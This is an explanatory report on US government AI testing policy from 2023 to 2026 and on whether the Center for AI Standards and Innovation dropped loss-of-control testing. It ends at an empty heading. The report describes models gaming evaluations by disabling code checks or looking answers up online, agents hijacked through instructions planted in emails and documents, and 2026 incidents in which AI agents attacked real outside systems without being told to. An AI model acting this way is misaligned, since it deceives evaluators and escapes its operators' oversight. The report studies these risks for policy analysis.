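# Did the US Center for AI Standards and Innovation turn away from loss-of-control risks? The 2025 "demonstrable risks" announcement and what followed

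## What the Commerce Department announced in June 2025

In June 2025, the US Commerce Department changed the name of its AI testing office from the US AI Safety Institute to the Center for AI Standards and Innovation (CAISI). At the same time, it announced that CAISI's evaluations would focus on "demonstrable risks, such as cybersecurity, biosecurity, and chemical weapons". Some commentators concluded that the government had turned away from loss of control, the risk that AI systems act against the intentions of the people responsible for them, in ways those people cannot readily stop or correct.

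Carvao (2025) saw a pivot away from long-term risk mitigation, while MacKenzie, in *Commerce Transforms Center for AI Standards and Innovation*, presented the change as the same core mission under a new name. The claim that the center turned away from loss-of-control risks can mean that the announcement did not mention them, that it ruled out work on them, or that the center stopped that work. The announcement's wording can settle whether the department mentioned these risks, but only the center's later work can show whether it stopped testing for them.

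### The institute before the change

The US government set up the AI Safety Institute in November 2023 to help the Commerce Department carry out the duties that President Joe Biden's executive order on AI had given it a month earlier, according to Nextgov's *NIST unveils strategic vision for AI safety work* (2024). The institute was part of the National Institute of Standards and Technology (NIST), a Commerce Department agency that develops measurement methods and technical standards but does not regulate companies.

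The institute's stated remit was broad. The department released a strategy for it in May 2024. *Commerce Department Releases Strategic Vision on AI Safety* (2024), from the American National Standards Institute (ANSI), a private body that coordinates standards, described the work as AI safety "across the spectrum of risks", including risks to national security, public safety and individual rights. Commerce Secretary Gina Raimondo also announced plans for a global network of such institutes, according to NIST's *U.S. Secretary of Commerce Gina Raimondo Releases Strategic Vision on AI Safety*. Elizabeth Kelly, the institute's first director, spoke in March 2024 about reducing the risks of AI models and about watermarking, which means marking synthetic content so that people can recognize it, according to Nextgov's *Commerce rebrands its AI Safety Institute*.

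The institute needed companies' consent to test anything before release. In August 2024 it signed memoranda with Anthropic and OpenAI that set out how it would get access to their major new models before and after public release (NIST, *U.S. AI Safety Institute Signs Agreements Regarding AI Safety Research*). The memoranda are not legally binding (Jackson, *OpenAI and Anthropic Sign Deals With U.S. AI Safety Institute*, 2024), and the institute had no power to block a release or order a company to fix anything. The office's budget is also small, at $10 million a year, about an eighth of its British counterpart's, according to ABC News' *Staff at the US center for AI safety* (2026).

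### Misuse, loss of control and how to test for them

Misuse means that a person uses an AI system to do harm, such as by getting a chatbot's help to break into a hospital's computers. The system is doing what its user wants. In a loss-of-control case, the system does something that the people responsible for it do not want, and they have trouble stopping it. For example, a company might assign an AI agent (a model that takes actions by itself, such as running commands on a computer) to speed up a program. Without being asked, the agent might switch off the company's monitoring software because it slows the program down, and then hide the change. The people who might have stopped the agent could then no longer see what it was doing.

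A capability evaluation measures what a model can do when someone directs it to. For example, the US institute gave a model 40 cybersecurity challenges and counted how many it solved. A propensity evaluation measures what a model tends to do without being told to, such as breaking rules or deceiving. A tester might give an agent a task that it can finish quickly only by opening a file its instructions forbid it to open, then count how often it opens the file.

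Capability evaluations provide most of the information needed to assess misuse risk, because the harmful intention comes from the user. For loss of control, a low score is some reassurance, since a model too weak to break into a computer is unlikely to break out of a secured one, whatever its tendencies. But a high score does not show whether the model would ever use the skill unasked.

### The statement of 3 June 2025

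The administration had first planned a different name. In May 2025, Axios' *AI Safety Institute to be renamed Center for AI Safety and Leadership* reported that an early draft of the press release kept "safety" in the name and gave the office largely the same responsibilities as before. On 27 May, Commerce Secretary Howard Lutnick still described the office as a place to ask "Is this a safe model?" and added "we're not going to regulate it", according to ETCentric's *Safety Institute Is Now Center for AI Standards and Innovation*.

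A week later, the U.S. Department of Commerce's *Statement from U.S. Secretary of Commerce Howard Lutnick* (2025) introduced a "Pro-Innovation, Pro-Science" center without "safety" in its name. Lutnick explained the change by saying that for too long "censorship and regulations have been used under the guise of national security", and that "Innovators will no longer be limited by these standards." In the next sentence, he promised that commercial AI systems would "remain secure to our national security standards". He did not name any regulation or act of censorship. The institute had issued no binding rules, so his remark is better evidence of the administration's attitude than of any particular activity it meant to end.

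The department then listed six tasks for the center:

1. Develop guidelines and best practices for measuring and improving the security of AI systems, and help industry develop voluntary standards.
2. Make voluntary agreements with companies that build or evaluate AI, and take the lead in unclassified evaluations of what AI systems can do that might endanger national security.
3. Assess the capabilities of US and adversary AI systems, the adoption of foreign systems and the state of international competition.
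4. Assess security vulnerabilities and malign foreign influence arising from the use of adversaries' AI systems, including "the possibility of backdoors and other covert, malicious behavior".
5. Work with the Departments of Defense, Energy and Homeland Security, the White House science office and the intelligence agencies on evaluation methods and on evaluations themselves.
6. Represent US interests abroad against "burdensome and unnecessary regulation" of American technology, and work for US dominance of international AI standards.

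The disputed sentence appears only in the task on voluntary agreements and unclassified evaluations. "In conducting these evaluations," the department wrote, CAISI "will focus on demonstrable risks, such as cybersecurity, biosecurity, and chemical weapons." The focus therefore applies to unclassified tests of capabilities that may threaten national security, not to the center's guidelines, its work with other agencies or its assessments of foreign systems. The department did not define "demonstrable", and it listed the three fields only as examples.

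The statement does not mention loss of control, autonomy or deception by AI systems, or use any equivalent phrase about American models. The closest passage is the one on "covert, malicious behavior", which concerns what a system does without its user's knowledge. A backdoor, for example, is a hidden feature that makes a system behave differently when it meets a certain trigger, such as by writing insecure code for particular customers. To find one, testers have to look for behavior that nobody requested, which requires some of the same methods as a propensity evaluation. But the department assigned this work only for adversaries' systems and listed it beside malign foreign influence. The concern is that a foreign developer or government planted the behavior on purpose. A model that escapes its own developer's control is a different case, and a US model that did so would fall outside this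 task.

### What the October 2024 memorandum required

Whether the department dropped anything depends on its earlier instructions, the most specific of which are in the National Security Memorandum on AI that President Biden signed on 24 October 2024. In section 3.3(c), the White House directed the Commerce Department, acting through the institute, to build a lasting capacity for voluntary, unclassified testing of advanced models before release. The tests were to include "risks relating to cybersecurity, biosecurity, chemical weapons, system autonomy, and other risks as appropriate". It assigned nuclear risks to the Department of Energy.

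The June 2025 sentence has the first three items of the 2024 memorandum's list in the same order and stops before the fourth, "system autonomy." Other phrases also match. In both texts, the office is the government's "primary" point of contact for AI developers and leads unclassified evaluations under voluntary arrangements. Whoever drafted the 2025 text probably had the 2024 one, or something derived from it, at hand, so the deletion was more likely deliberate than an oversight. The department gave no reason for it. The department also did not mention the memorandum, a presidential directive that a cabinet secretary's press release does not repeal.

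A later paragraph of the memorandum, 3.3(e)(i), shows roughly what the White House had in mind. Within 180 days, and "subject to private sector cooperation", the institute was to try to test at least two frontier models (the most advanced of their time) before release. It was to assess their ability to aid offensive cyber operations, speed up the development of biological or chemical weapons, "autonomously carry out malicious behavior", and automate the development and deployment of other models with such capabilities.

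The order treated autonomy as a capability. The institute was to find out whether a model could carry out malicious behavior by itself, not whether it would do so against its developer's wishes. The term "system autonomy" and the clause on other risks were loose enough to allow propensity evaluations, but the order did not require them. The same paragraph also called for guidance to developers, and it left autonomy out of the listed topics, which were measuring capabilities relevant to weapons and cyberattacks, societal risks such as harassment and impersonation, preventing improper use, testing safeguards, and managing risk through a model's life.

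In the memorandum, the White House also wanted the voluntary tests to address, as appropriate, risks to human rights, civil rights and civil liberties, such as those involving privacy, discrimination and bias, and freedom of expression. The 2025 list of tasks omits all of these, along with system autonomy. Lutnick's complaint about censorship fits these risks much better than it fits tests of autonomous systems, so it does not easily explain why autonomy was dropped.

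### What the first joint test measured

The institute published its first pre-deployment evaluation on 19 November 2024. It had tested an upgraded version of Anthropic's Claude 3.5 Sonnet with the UK AI Safety Institute, which became the UK AI Security Institute (UK AISI) in February 2025. Anthropic had released the model on 22 October, two days before Biden signed the memorandum, so the two institutes were not responding to the memorandum when they chose what to measure.

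NIST's *Pre-Deployment Evaluation of Anthropic's Upgraded Claude 3.5 Sonnet* gives results in four domains. The figures in brackets are for the best of three comparison models: the earlier Claude 3.5 Sonnet, OpenAI's o1-preview and OpenAI's GPT-4o.

| Domain | US institute | UK institute |
|---|---|---|
| Biology | Multiple-choice research questions: in most cases well below human experts, at times above them with bioinformatics tools | No published findings |
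| Cyber | 40 public challenges: solved 32.5% (35%) | 47 challenges: solved 36% of those at "apprentice" level (29%) |
| Software and AI development | Improving machine-learning models: average score 57% (48%) | Software engineering 66% (64%); general reasoning 47% (35%) |
| Safeguards | Public jailbreaks got past the safeguards in most cases | Public and private jailbreaks routinely got past them |

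The safeguard tests dealt with misuse, since a jailbreak is an input designed to make a model answer requests it should refuse. The biology and cyber tests dealt with what a malicious user might get from the model. The software and AI development tests come closest to loss of control, because a model that can improve other models could in principle speed up AI development with less human involvement. In the US version, the agent had to improve the quality or speed of a machine-learning model and was scored on a scale where 0% meant no improvement and 100% meant the most that humans had achieved. But the reason NIST gave for running these tests was more modest, namely that AI systems could help make existing technologies more effective.

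The method also shows that this was a capability evaluation. According to the technical report (US AISI and UK AISI, 2024), the testing software sent the model a task, a list of tools and a record of the steps so far. The model wrote out some reasoning and proposed an action, the software ran that action in a sealed-off virtual computer, and the result went into the next prompt, until the model finished or ran out of steps. Before the full run, staff ran trials on a development set and adjusted prompts and environments to fix problems that might be holding the model back. For many tasks they reported "Pass@N", the share of tasks on which the agent succeeded in at least one of N attempts. These choices make sense for measuring how much a model can do for someone who wants a result. They would suit a propensity evaluation poorly, because that kind of evaluation tests what the model does when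 nobody is steering it toward the behavior in question.

The report's table of contents lists no evaluation of deception, rule-breaking, resistance to oversight or any other uninstructed behavior. US AISI and UK AISI limited the findings to "model capabilities and safeguards across a narrow set of domains". In December 2024, US AISI and UK AISI (2024) ran a second joint test, on OpenAI's o1.

The institute therefore had little public loss-of-control testing to drop. It had been instructed to cover system autonomy, had run some relevant capability tests, and had said it planned to widen its evaluations. It may have done more in private; the British institute withheld its biology findings, and the US institute could have withheld findings in other areas. But the claim that the 2025 announcement ended an established program of loss-of-control testing needs evidence from outside this first joint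 test.

### The second change of name

The office changed its name again in autumn 2026. Lawler (2026) reported in *Trump and CEOs try to shed AI's toxic branding* that President Donald Trump declared "super intelligence" the executive branch's preferred term for AI on 29 September. By 12 October, Reuters was calling the office the Center for Advancing Innovation and Standards for Super Intelligence, or CAISSI (*US AI testing agency officials to move to White House*, 2026).

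NIST revised the center's web page to match. On 24 November 2026 the page, *Center for Advancing Innovation and Standards for Super Intelligence (CAISSI)*, still listed the six tasks of June 2025, with "SI" in place of "AI" and "NIST staff" in place of the agency's Information Technology Laboratory. It also still included the sentence on "demonstrable risks", with the same three examples.

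## Two readings of "demonstrable risks"

### The case for a turn away

Soon after the June 2025 announcement, the journalist Garrison Lovely pointed out in posts that it left out loss of control. Lovely wrote that the omission was notable but did not necessarily rule out work on risks from rogue AI, and that ruling out such work would depart from policy under President Biden. The White House's October 2024 memorandum supports that last point, since it named "system autonomy" as a risk for the office to test.

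Later that week, Transformer's *The moratorium fight continues*, an issue of a weekly AI newsletter, credited Lovely with noting that loss-of-control risks were "noticeably not mentioned", but omitted the caveat. The line is accurate, but someone who reads only that can easily take "not mentioned" to mean "excluded". The issue did not draw that conclusion, and a few lines earlier it said the center would "do much of the same work" as before.

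Paulo Carvão, a former IBM executive now at Harvard Kennedy School, took a firmer view over the following month. On 4 June, he wrote that the announcement confirmed the administration's commitment to AI standards while moving the emphasis "from safety to secure innovation". On 3 July, *Renaming the US AI Safety Institute Is About Priorities, Not Semantics* (Carvão, Yashiro and Jeloka, 2025) described a pivot from long-term risk mitigation and public accountability to innovation, speed and global competitiveness. It still called the shift "subtle" and said that the center "appears to be" aligning itself with companies such as OpenAI, but it concluded that the new name "codifies governing intent".

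Carvão and colleagues relied mostly on evidence about the administration's general priorities. They cited Lutnick's complaint about censorship and regulation, a failed attempt in Congress to pause state AI laws, and OpenAI's March proposal to turn the institute into a single "front door" to the government. They had also analyzed 10,068 public comments that the White House received while preparing its AI policy. Close to 94% of civil society responses focused on the public interest, responsible AI and safety, while 41% of submissions from large technology companies favored faster development. They did not discuss the sentence on demonstrable risks or mention loss of control by name.

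But they did give a good reason to worry about it. They wrote that a focus on security is "measurable, but potentially narrow", whereas a commitment to safety includes long-term risks and catastrophic threats. An office that prefers what it can easily measure will tend to spend its time on the hacking challenges and biology questions it already has. It can then keep putting off the harder question of what a model might do unasked, without anyone deciding to drop the subject.

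### The case for continuity

Brad Carson, president of the advocacy group Americans for Responsible Innovation, called the change a "continuation of the Institute's core mission under a new name", according to MacKenzie. Thomas Brewster of Forbes also thought the center would do many of the same things. FedScoop, a government technology news site, saw the new name as a shift away from safety and toward rapid development, but reported that the office's primary role "appears to be more or less the same".

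The list of tasks gives them good grounds. The center kept its place in NIST, its voluntary agreements with companies and its role in unclassified evaluations. Its survival had also been in doubt. CSET, a research center at Georgetown University, explained that President Trump had rolled back Biden's executive order on AI, the institute's first director had resigned in February, and the administration had left the institute's staff out of its delegation to an AI summit in Paris. In late May, the Republican chair and the top Democrat of the House committee on the Chinese Communist Party wrote to Lutnick stressing the institute's value in preparing for China's progress in AI. The June statement looked like continuity when compared with abolition, but like a cut when compared with the 2024 memorandum.

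Carson also had a practical reason to stress continuity. He said that lawmakers now had to give the center "sufficient resources and authority", and it is easier to ask Congress for money for an office that both parties already support. He praised the center's focus on security vulnerabilities, model evaluation, and the risks of domestic and foreign models, but he did not say that work on loss of control would continue. The center could do everything he praised and still drop its tests of autonomy, so Carson and Lovely could both be right.

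Some accounts went further than Lutnick's quoted remarks. MeriTalk, a trade publication, reported that he had indicated the change "won't abandon safety concerns", but in the statement it quoted, he promised only that AI systems will remain secure to national security standards. Washington AI Network's *Commerce Secretary Lutnick Announces New Center for AI Standards and Innovation* (2025) erred in the other direction by describing President Trump as closing the institute. The write-up covered the network's gala, where Lutnick spoke on the evening of the announcement. In the quoted remarks, he only called the center "a place where people voluntarily go to drive analysis and standards", which leaves open what risks they would analyze.

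### What "such as" leaves open

The disputed sentence does not imply that the center would stop testing for loss of control. It introduces cybersecurity, biosecurity and chemical weapons with "such as", which marks them as examples rather than a complete list. The word "focus" is also weaker than "only".

Within two months of the announcement, the White House had extended the center's evaluations beyond the three examples to radiological, nuclear and explosive weapons, but not to autonomy. In its AI Action Plan of 23 July 2025, reproduced in AGORA's *2025 AI Action Plan* (2025), it told the center to lead evaluations of frontier models for national security risks, together with agencies that have expertise in cyber risks and in chemical, biological, radiological, nuclear or explosive weapons.

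The three examples in the June statement also suggest what other risks it covers. All three are natural subjects for tests of misuse, which differ in kind from a test of whether a model deceives its operator. But the department applied the sentence to "AI capabilities that may pose risks to national security", and some capabilities matter for loss of control as well. For example, the center could test whether a model can carry out a long cyberattack without human help, or copy itself to another computer. These tests fit the wording more easily than tests of what a model does without being asked.

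Even so, a list can influence what the center tests without excluding anything. The center has a small budget and cannot test everything. An employee can cite the secretary's statement to justify a test on chemical weapons, but would have to justify a test of deception without it. Companies, which take part voluntarily, can also see which tests the department has asked for. The omission is therefore decent evidence that loss of control had become a lower priority, but not that the department had forbidden work on it.

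### What "demonstrable" could mean

The department left "demonstrable" undefined. It could mean that a risk has already caused harm, which would exclude a loss of control that has not yet happened, but this reading fits the department's own examples badly. The department listed biosecurity and chemical weapons as dangers to measure, not as attacks that AI had already helped carry out. In the Action Plan, the White House wrote that the most powerful systems "may pose novel national security risks in the near future", such as cyberattacks and biological and chemical weapons. It wanted to understand such risks "as they emerge", which would make little sense if the center could examine only harms that had already occurred.

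More plausibly, a demonstrable risk is one that testers can show in an experiment. Loss of control arguably met that standard even in June 2025. The issue of Transformer that reported the center's new name also linked to a Wall Street Journal article by Judd Rosenblatt on AI models evading shutdown, and to a criticism of it by Dean Ball. Another link was to research by Apollo, an AI safety group, which had found that language models "often know when they are being evaluated". That finding makes demonstration harder, because if a model can detect a test, its good behavior there is weaker evidence of how it will behave elsewhere.

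Whether a risk counts as "demonstrable" also depends on how much a test has to show. The Institute for Security and Technology's *AI Loss of Control Risk* (2026) still describes loss of control as "a hypothetical state", in which a system departs so far from its authorized limits that its operator can no longer prevent, constrain or reverse the results. No laboratory can safely demonstrate either that state or a biological attack in full. For biological attacks, testers instead ask whether a model can help with some of the steps. They can study loss of control in the same way, by checking whether a model breaks a rule, hides that it did so or interferes with monitoring.

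A stricter standard would require agreed methods of measurement, which few risks have. The Institute for Security and Technology (2026), commenting on a proposed federal framework for AI, objected that loss of control, cyber capability, and chemical, biological, radiological and nuclear capability all lack agreed evaluation methods. The department's own three examples would therefore fail this standard along with loss of control.

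By the summer of 2026, there was much more evidence of AI systems acting without instructions. UK AISI disclosed that during a routine cyber evaluation, AI agents had taken "sustained, unsanctioned action directed at real people and organisations". In July, the Center for a New American Security (CNAS 2026) called an incident involving OpenAI and Hugging Face, a company that hosts AI models, "a warning shot". It urged policymakers to expand the government's ability to evaluate emerging risks through the Center for AI Standards and Innovation. These cases make uninstructed behavior a demonstrable risk in either sense of the word, because testers observed it and it affected outsiders. They do not show that people are about to lose control of AI permanently.

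But companies hold much of the evidence. CNAS cited Ryan Greenblatt, chief scientist at the AI safety group Redwood Research, who pointed out that companies face more pressure to disclose incidents that harm third parties than incidents that stay inside their own systems. If the center waits for public proof before it studies a risk, it may miss the cases that developers can most easily keep private.

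### What the White House asked for in July 2025

The Action Plan shows official intent better than one sentence in a press release does. Researchers at the Institute for AI Policy and Strategy (IAPS) counted 17 mentions of the center in the plan. The White House wanted the center to evaluate frontier models, look for backdoors and other malicious behavior in adversaries' systems, test Chinese models for censorship, and help federal agencies run their own evaluations. It also wanted the center to recruit leading AI researchers and help prepare for AI incidents.

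One section, "Invest in AI Interpretability, Control, and Robustness Breakthroughs", bears directly on loss of control. In it, the White House acknowledged that developers often cannot explain why a model produced a particular output, which makes its behavior hard to predict. It told the Defense Advanced Research Projects Agency, the Pentagon's research arm, to work with the center and the National Science Foundation on a program covering interpretability (the study of what happens inside a model), AI control systems and resistance to attack. The center was also to help organize a hackathon in which academics would test AI systems for transparency, effectiveness, "use control" and security vulnerabilities.

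AI safety researchers use "control" for methods that prevent an AI system from doing serious harm even if it is trying to. The White House did not define the word. It justified the research by saying that unpredictable systems are hard to use in defense and other work where lives are at stake, and it did not mention systems escaping human control. Still, the same research could help with both unpredictability and loss of control. An administration that wanted the center to avoid loss-of-control work entirely would probably not have given it a part in this program.

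Outside experts were divided, sometimes within the same institution. In *Ten Highlights of the White House's AI Action Plan*, Bullock (2025) welcomed the planned national security evaluations and the discussion of interpretability and control. Joe O'Brien of IAPS called the research program "great to see", but he and his colleague Oliver Guest also wrote that the focus on a race with China "downplays" the risk of powerful AI systems operating outside any human's control. The Institute for Security and Technology's *IST Statement on President Trump's AI Action Plan and Related Executive Orders* called the Action Plan a missed opportunity to address the unprecedented future power of AI.

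The best official evidence for a turn away came a day after the plan. Michael Kratsios, director of the White House Office of Science and Technology Policy, told an audience of technology companies that the Biden administration had "hijacked" NIST and turned it into an agency for evaluating model safety. He said "we kind of lost our way there" about the institute's "x-risk evals" (tests for existential risks), according to FedScoop's *Kratsios*. He wanted NIST to return to standards and measurement science, so that industry could then run whatever evaluations it liked.

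Kratsios was plainly hostile to the kind of work that many people associate with loss of control. But he was objecting to government safety evaluations in general, and taken literally, his remarks would also apply to tests for cyberattacks and biological weapons, which the White House had just told the center to lead. His description also fits the institute's first published evaluation poorly, since that evaluation had not tested for uninstructed behavior. In January 2026, Kratsios again praised the replacement of the safety institute, in testimony to a House panel. Roll Call's *White House holds back on national AI framework specifics* (2026) reports that he complained of "political rhetoric" in NIST's work and welcomed an order to remove references to misinformation, diversity and climate change from its guidance on AI risk. These complaints have little to do with AI systems escaping control.

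### What each reading predicts

If the center turned away from loss of control, its tests of American models should cover only cyber, biological and chemical risks, and its guidance on AI agents should deal with outside attackers rather than agents that misbehave unprompted. It should also do little when new evidence of loss of control appears, leaving the subject to companies or foreign institutes even after incidents like those of 2026.

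If the mission continued, the center should keep testing much the same things as in 2024, including models' ability to develop software and improve other models. The institute had published little on uninstructed behavior, so continuity alone is no reason to expect many published tests of it from the center. A lack of such tests in late 2025 would therefore fit both readings. The readings lead to different expectations once loss of control can be shown in tests and incidents. If "such as" left the list open, the center should then start to measure what AI agents do without instructions, issue guidance on how to contain them, and treat their failures as part of its job.

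## What the center has tested and published since

### Reports on Chinese models

The two readings lead to different predictions about tests of American models, but the center's public reports are almost all about Chinese ones. Since June 2025, every report on a particular model in NIST's list of the center's updates has covered a Chinese system. The center evaluated several DeepSeek models in September 2025 and DeepSeek V4 Pro in April 2026. It then reported on Z.ai's GLM-5.2 and Moonshot AI's Kimi K3 in July 2026, and on Z.ai's GLM-5.3 in September.

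Most of these are open-weight models, which anyone can download and run. The center can therefore test them without asking the developer, whereas it needs an American company's consent to test a model before release. Assessing adversaries' systems is also one of the center's six tasks. The sentence on "demonstrable risks" does not apply to that task, so it alone does not explain the omissions in the reports on Chinese models.

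According to a summary on Longterm Wiki, a reference site, the center compared three DeepSeek models with models from OpenAI and Anthropic on 19 measures, and the American models did better on most of them. The center also reported security weaknesses in DeepSeek's models and censorship in their answers. If a developer trained its model to censor answers, the model is still under the developer's control, even though the user did not ask for the censorship, and the concern is foreign influence.

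### What the center measured in GLM-5.2

The center's report on GLM-5.2, which NIST (2026) released on 17 July 2026, gives a detailed picture of these evaluations. CAISI's *Assessment of Z.ai’s GLM-5.2* (2026) has sections on general capabilities, cyber capabilities, agent hijacking and safeguards. The center concluded that GLM-5.2 was probably the most capable open-weight model at its release, and about as capable overall as a model that OpenAI had released six months earlier. These are some of the capability scores, in percent, with those of two Anthropic models (Claude Mythos Preview and Claude Opus 4.8) and OpenAI's GPT-5.5:

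| Test | GLM-5.2 | Mythos Preview | Opus 4.8 | GPT-5.5 |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Building attacks on known flaws in browser software | 21.4 | 57.2 | 38.1 | 40.7 |
| Solving difficult hacking challenges | 39.3 | 65.6 | 48.4 | 70.5 |
| Rewriting programs in another programming language | 41.7 | 80.1 | 60.7 | 78.0 |
| Answering olympiad-level science questions | 74.5 | 83.0 | 79.5 | 79.0 |

In the section on agent hijacking, the center tested whether an attacker could take over an AI agent by planting instructions in the emails, calendar entries or documents it reads. None of 31 publicly known attacks worked on GLM-5.2. The center then used its own software to search for attacks tailored to each model. GLM-5.2 withstood these attacks longer than the other open-weight models, but not as long as the American ones. This is the part of the report closest to loss of control, because a hijacked agent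 acts against its operator's wishes. But the agent is following an attacker's instructions, so the test does not show what it would do if nobody interfered.

The safeguard tests were about misuse. GLM-5.2 refused most of 30 openly malicious hacking requests. It did not refuse any of ten tasks in which the center asked it to build a working attack without stating a malicious purpose. It also answered sensitive biology questions more often than the American models did.

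The GLM-5.2 report has no section on deception, rule-breaking or resistance to oversight. Its software tests cover fixing bugs and rewriting programs, but not improving other machine-learning models, an ability the institute had tested for in 2024. It also has no section on backdoors, even though the Commerce Department had told the center to look for them in adversaries' systems. A topic's absence from a public report is therefore weak evidence that the department wanted the center to drop it.

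### Autonomy in the later reports

The center and UK AISI jointly tested Kimi K3's ability to carry out cyberattacks, which matters for loss of control as well as for misuse. In *UK AISI / CAISI Preliminary Assessment of Kimi K3's Cyber Capabilities* (2026), they had the model attack a simulated corporate network. The attack has 32 steps and would take a human expert about 20 hours. Kimi K3 reached step 17 on average and completed the attack in one of ten attempts, while the most capable American models reached 28.5 steps on average.

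The simulated attack is the kind of autonomy test the White House requested in its October 2024 memorandum, so the center kept measuring at least one form of autonomy after the department dropped the term from its list. But it measured autonomy as a capability, and UK AISI and CAISI concluded that Kimi K3 can attack small, weakly defended networks by itself "when directed to do so". They noted that the simulated network had no active defenders, which made the attack easier than a real one.

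The center's report on GLM-5.3 appears to be narrower than its report on GLM-5.2. *GLM-5.3 and the spread of advanced cyber capabilities* (Fasano, Fleischer and colleagues, 2026), an analysis from Anthropic, describes the center's GLM-5.3 report as an assessment of the model's cyber capabilities. Evidence about whether GLM-5.3 follows instructions came from Irregular, a private AI security company. Irregular found that the model repeatedly ignored instructions in tests separate from the company's simulated cyberattacks, according to AsiaOne's *Chinese AI model carries out complex cyberattacks in controlled tests, researchers say* (2026). Irregular reported this within three months of the model's release, so such tests were feasible for the models the center was evaluating.

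### Models that cheated on the center's tests

The center has published some evidence of uninstructed behavior. In a December 2025 write-up for the center, Hamin and Edelman described how AI agents had cheated on its coding and cybersecurity tests. Staff built an AI tool to search transcripts of past evaluations, then looked for cases where a model had exploited a gap between what a task was supposed to measure and how it actually worked. Some models had looked up answers online. Others had disabled the checks on the code they were writing, or crashed a server when the task was to exploit a particular flaw in it.

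On the center's internal version of CVE-Bench, a cybersecurity test, models succeeded by cheating in at least 4.8% of transcripts. The rate was at least 0.3% on Cybench, another cybersecurity test. On SWE-bench Verified, a coding test, models succeeded by looking up solutions in at least 0.1% of transcripts and by disabling checks in at least 0.2%. The true rates may be higher because the search may have missed some cases. Hamin and Edelman gave the rates by test and not by model, so readers cannot use them to compare different companies' models.

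The center wanted to make its measurements more accurate. If a model finds the answer online, its score no longer shows how well it can hack or program. In the background to the write-up, NIST explains that the center counted a solution as cheating even if no rule had forbidden it, and did not consider whether the model should have known better. The rates therefore don't measure how often models knowingly disobey. NIST describes models' willingness to violate the spirit of their instructions as "a separate and important issue".

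They may also be a poor guide to how models behave when honest success is impossible. NIST cites an experiment by researchers from Carnegie Mellon University and Anthropic, who built versions of common tests that were impossible to solve as intended. Some leading models cheated in most cases, and more capable models generally cheated more. That experiment comes much closer to a propensity evaluation, because the researchers deliberately created conditions that encouraged cheating and counted how often models cheated.

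The center's advice could still help with such work. Hamin and Edelman recommended that evaluators review transcripts, close loopholes and put clear rules in their prompts. If a prompt clearly forbids something and the model does it anyway, the evaluator doesn't have to wonder whether the model misunderstood the task.

### Misaligned behavior as a security risk

In January 2026, the center went further and asked companies and researchers for advice on securing AI agents. Most of the examples in its request were attacks, such as agent hijacking and backdoors. But MeriTalk quotes a passage in which the center said it was also interested in security methods for models that nobody has tampered with and that may still threaten data and computer systems, including models that may "pursue misaligned objectives". The goals of such models differ from those of the people responsible for them, which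 is the central worry in most accounts of loss of control.

The center also asked respondents to leave out the misuse of agents for cyberattacks unless it directly affected the security of the agents themselves. So the request covered misaligned behavior and mostly excluded misuse, the opposite of what one would expect if the center had given up on loss of control to concentrate on misuse. The request came about six months before that summer's incidents made the subject hard to avoid.

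However, the request treats misalignment as a problem of computer security, a field that normally aims to keep data secret (confidentiality), keep systems running (availability) and prevent unauthorized changes (integrity). An agent that deletes its operator's files would clearly count as a security problem, but one that misleads its operator about its reasoning, without touching any data or system, might not. MeriTalk presented the request as part of the administration's push to move NIST from existential risk evaluations to security practices and measurement. That may be a fair account of the administration's aims, but the passage on misaligned objectives shows that some of the same concerns remained, now treated as security issues.

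### The incidents of 2026

NIST had also begun to prepare for AI incidents. It held a workshop on 14 May 2026, with more than 400 participants, after the AI Action Plan called for better incident response. Raunak, for NIST's Information Technology Laboratory, and Cihon, for the center, set out the problem in their presentation, *AI Incident Management* (2026). The resulting report covers attacks on AI systems as well as harm from "misuse, malfunction, or unintended actions", according to NIST's *Workshop on SI Incident Management* (2026).

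In July and August, the public learned that AI systems from three American companies, OpenAI, Anthropic and Meta, had broken into outsiders' computers during tests (Taylor, 2026, *AI Systems Are Getting More Powerful*). Anthropic later reported that its models' instructions had described the setting as a simulation, but a misconfiguration had connected them to the internet. The company judged the models' behavior misaligned because they had discounted evidence that their surroundings were real.

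These cases are hard to classify as either misuse or loss of control. Testers had asked the models to attack something as part of cybersecurity tests, but nobody had asked them to attack real targets. At least in Anthropic's case, a human mistake gave the models a route to those targets.

### The October 2026 guidance on control incidents

In October, the center published guidance on such events with the National Security Agency and the Cybersecurity and Infrastructure Security Agency. NIST, NSA and CISA's *Key Practices for Incident Readiness and Response* (2026) uses "super intelligence" for AI, as the administration now prefers, and introduces the term "SI control incident". In such an incident, one or more AI agents take "significant uninstructed actions" that compromise the explicit or implicit policies, controls or security measures the operator uses to define the agent's task or ensure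 human oversight.

"Uninstructed" means that neither the operator nor an adversary directed the agent to take the action. NIST, NSA and CISA count the actions of hijacked agents and models with planted backdoors as instructed, so these are excluded. The center's published hijacking tests, such as those on GLM-5.2, therefore measure a risk outside its own definition of a control incident.

NIST, NSA and CISA also distinguish control incidents, which an AI system causes, from cybersecurity incidents, which target a computer system or its information. The two can overlap, as when an agent breaks into another company's network without being told to. But an agent could also cause a control incident by making an unauthorized payment, contacting outsiders or moving machinery. The agencies' examples include an agent that exploits a weakness caused by human error, so an operator's mistake does not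 disqualify an event, and a case like Anthropic's could still count as a control incident.

The definition is broader than loss of control in one respect, because an agent that breaks a significant limit has caused a control incident even if its operator stops it immediately. The definition includes events inside a company that affect no one else, and the guidance also covers near misses.

NIST, NSA and CISA divide ten practices into five stages: prepare, detect, respond, recover and report. The last stage includes notifying the government and sharing information publicly. The practices also cover agents that might copy a model, a classic loss-of-control concern because a copy could keep running after the operator shuts down the original. The guidance is mainly for organizations that train or evaluate highly capable agents on long tasks with little human supervision.

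All ten practices are voluntary, so a company can ignore them or decline to report an incident. The guidance also does not show that the center has begun to measure how often models cause control incidents. But it is the clearest evidence that the center treats loss of control as part of its work. Under the continuity reading, we would expect the center to issue guidance on containing agents once uninstructed behavior became a demonstrable risk. It did so within about three months of the first disclosures.

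### Guidance on how to evaluate models

The center's guidance on evaluation has mostly covered general methods. NIST's *Towards Best Practices for Automated Benchmark Evaluations* invited comments until 31 March 2026 on draft practices for automatically testing language models and AI agents. NIST says another publication, NIST AI 800-3, covers the statistics of evaluating language models. Evaluators could apply much of this guidance to either capabilities or propensities.

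The newest draft, NIST's *Towards Best Practices for Evaluating SI-Driven Uplift* (2026), was published on 24 November and is open for comment until 22 February 2027. Uplift is the extra ability that people gain from using an AI system, and researchers can measure it by comparing how well people do a task with and without the system. This is especially useful for judging misuse, because it shows how much a model would help someone who already wants to do harm. It is much less useful for predicting what an agent would do without instructions.

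### What the British institute publishes

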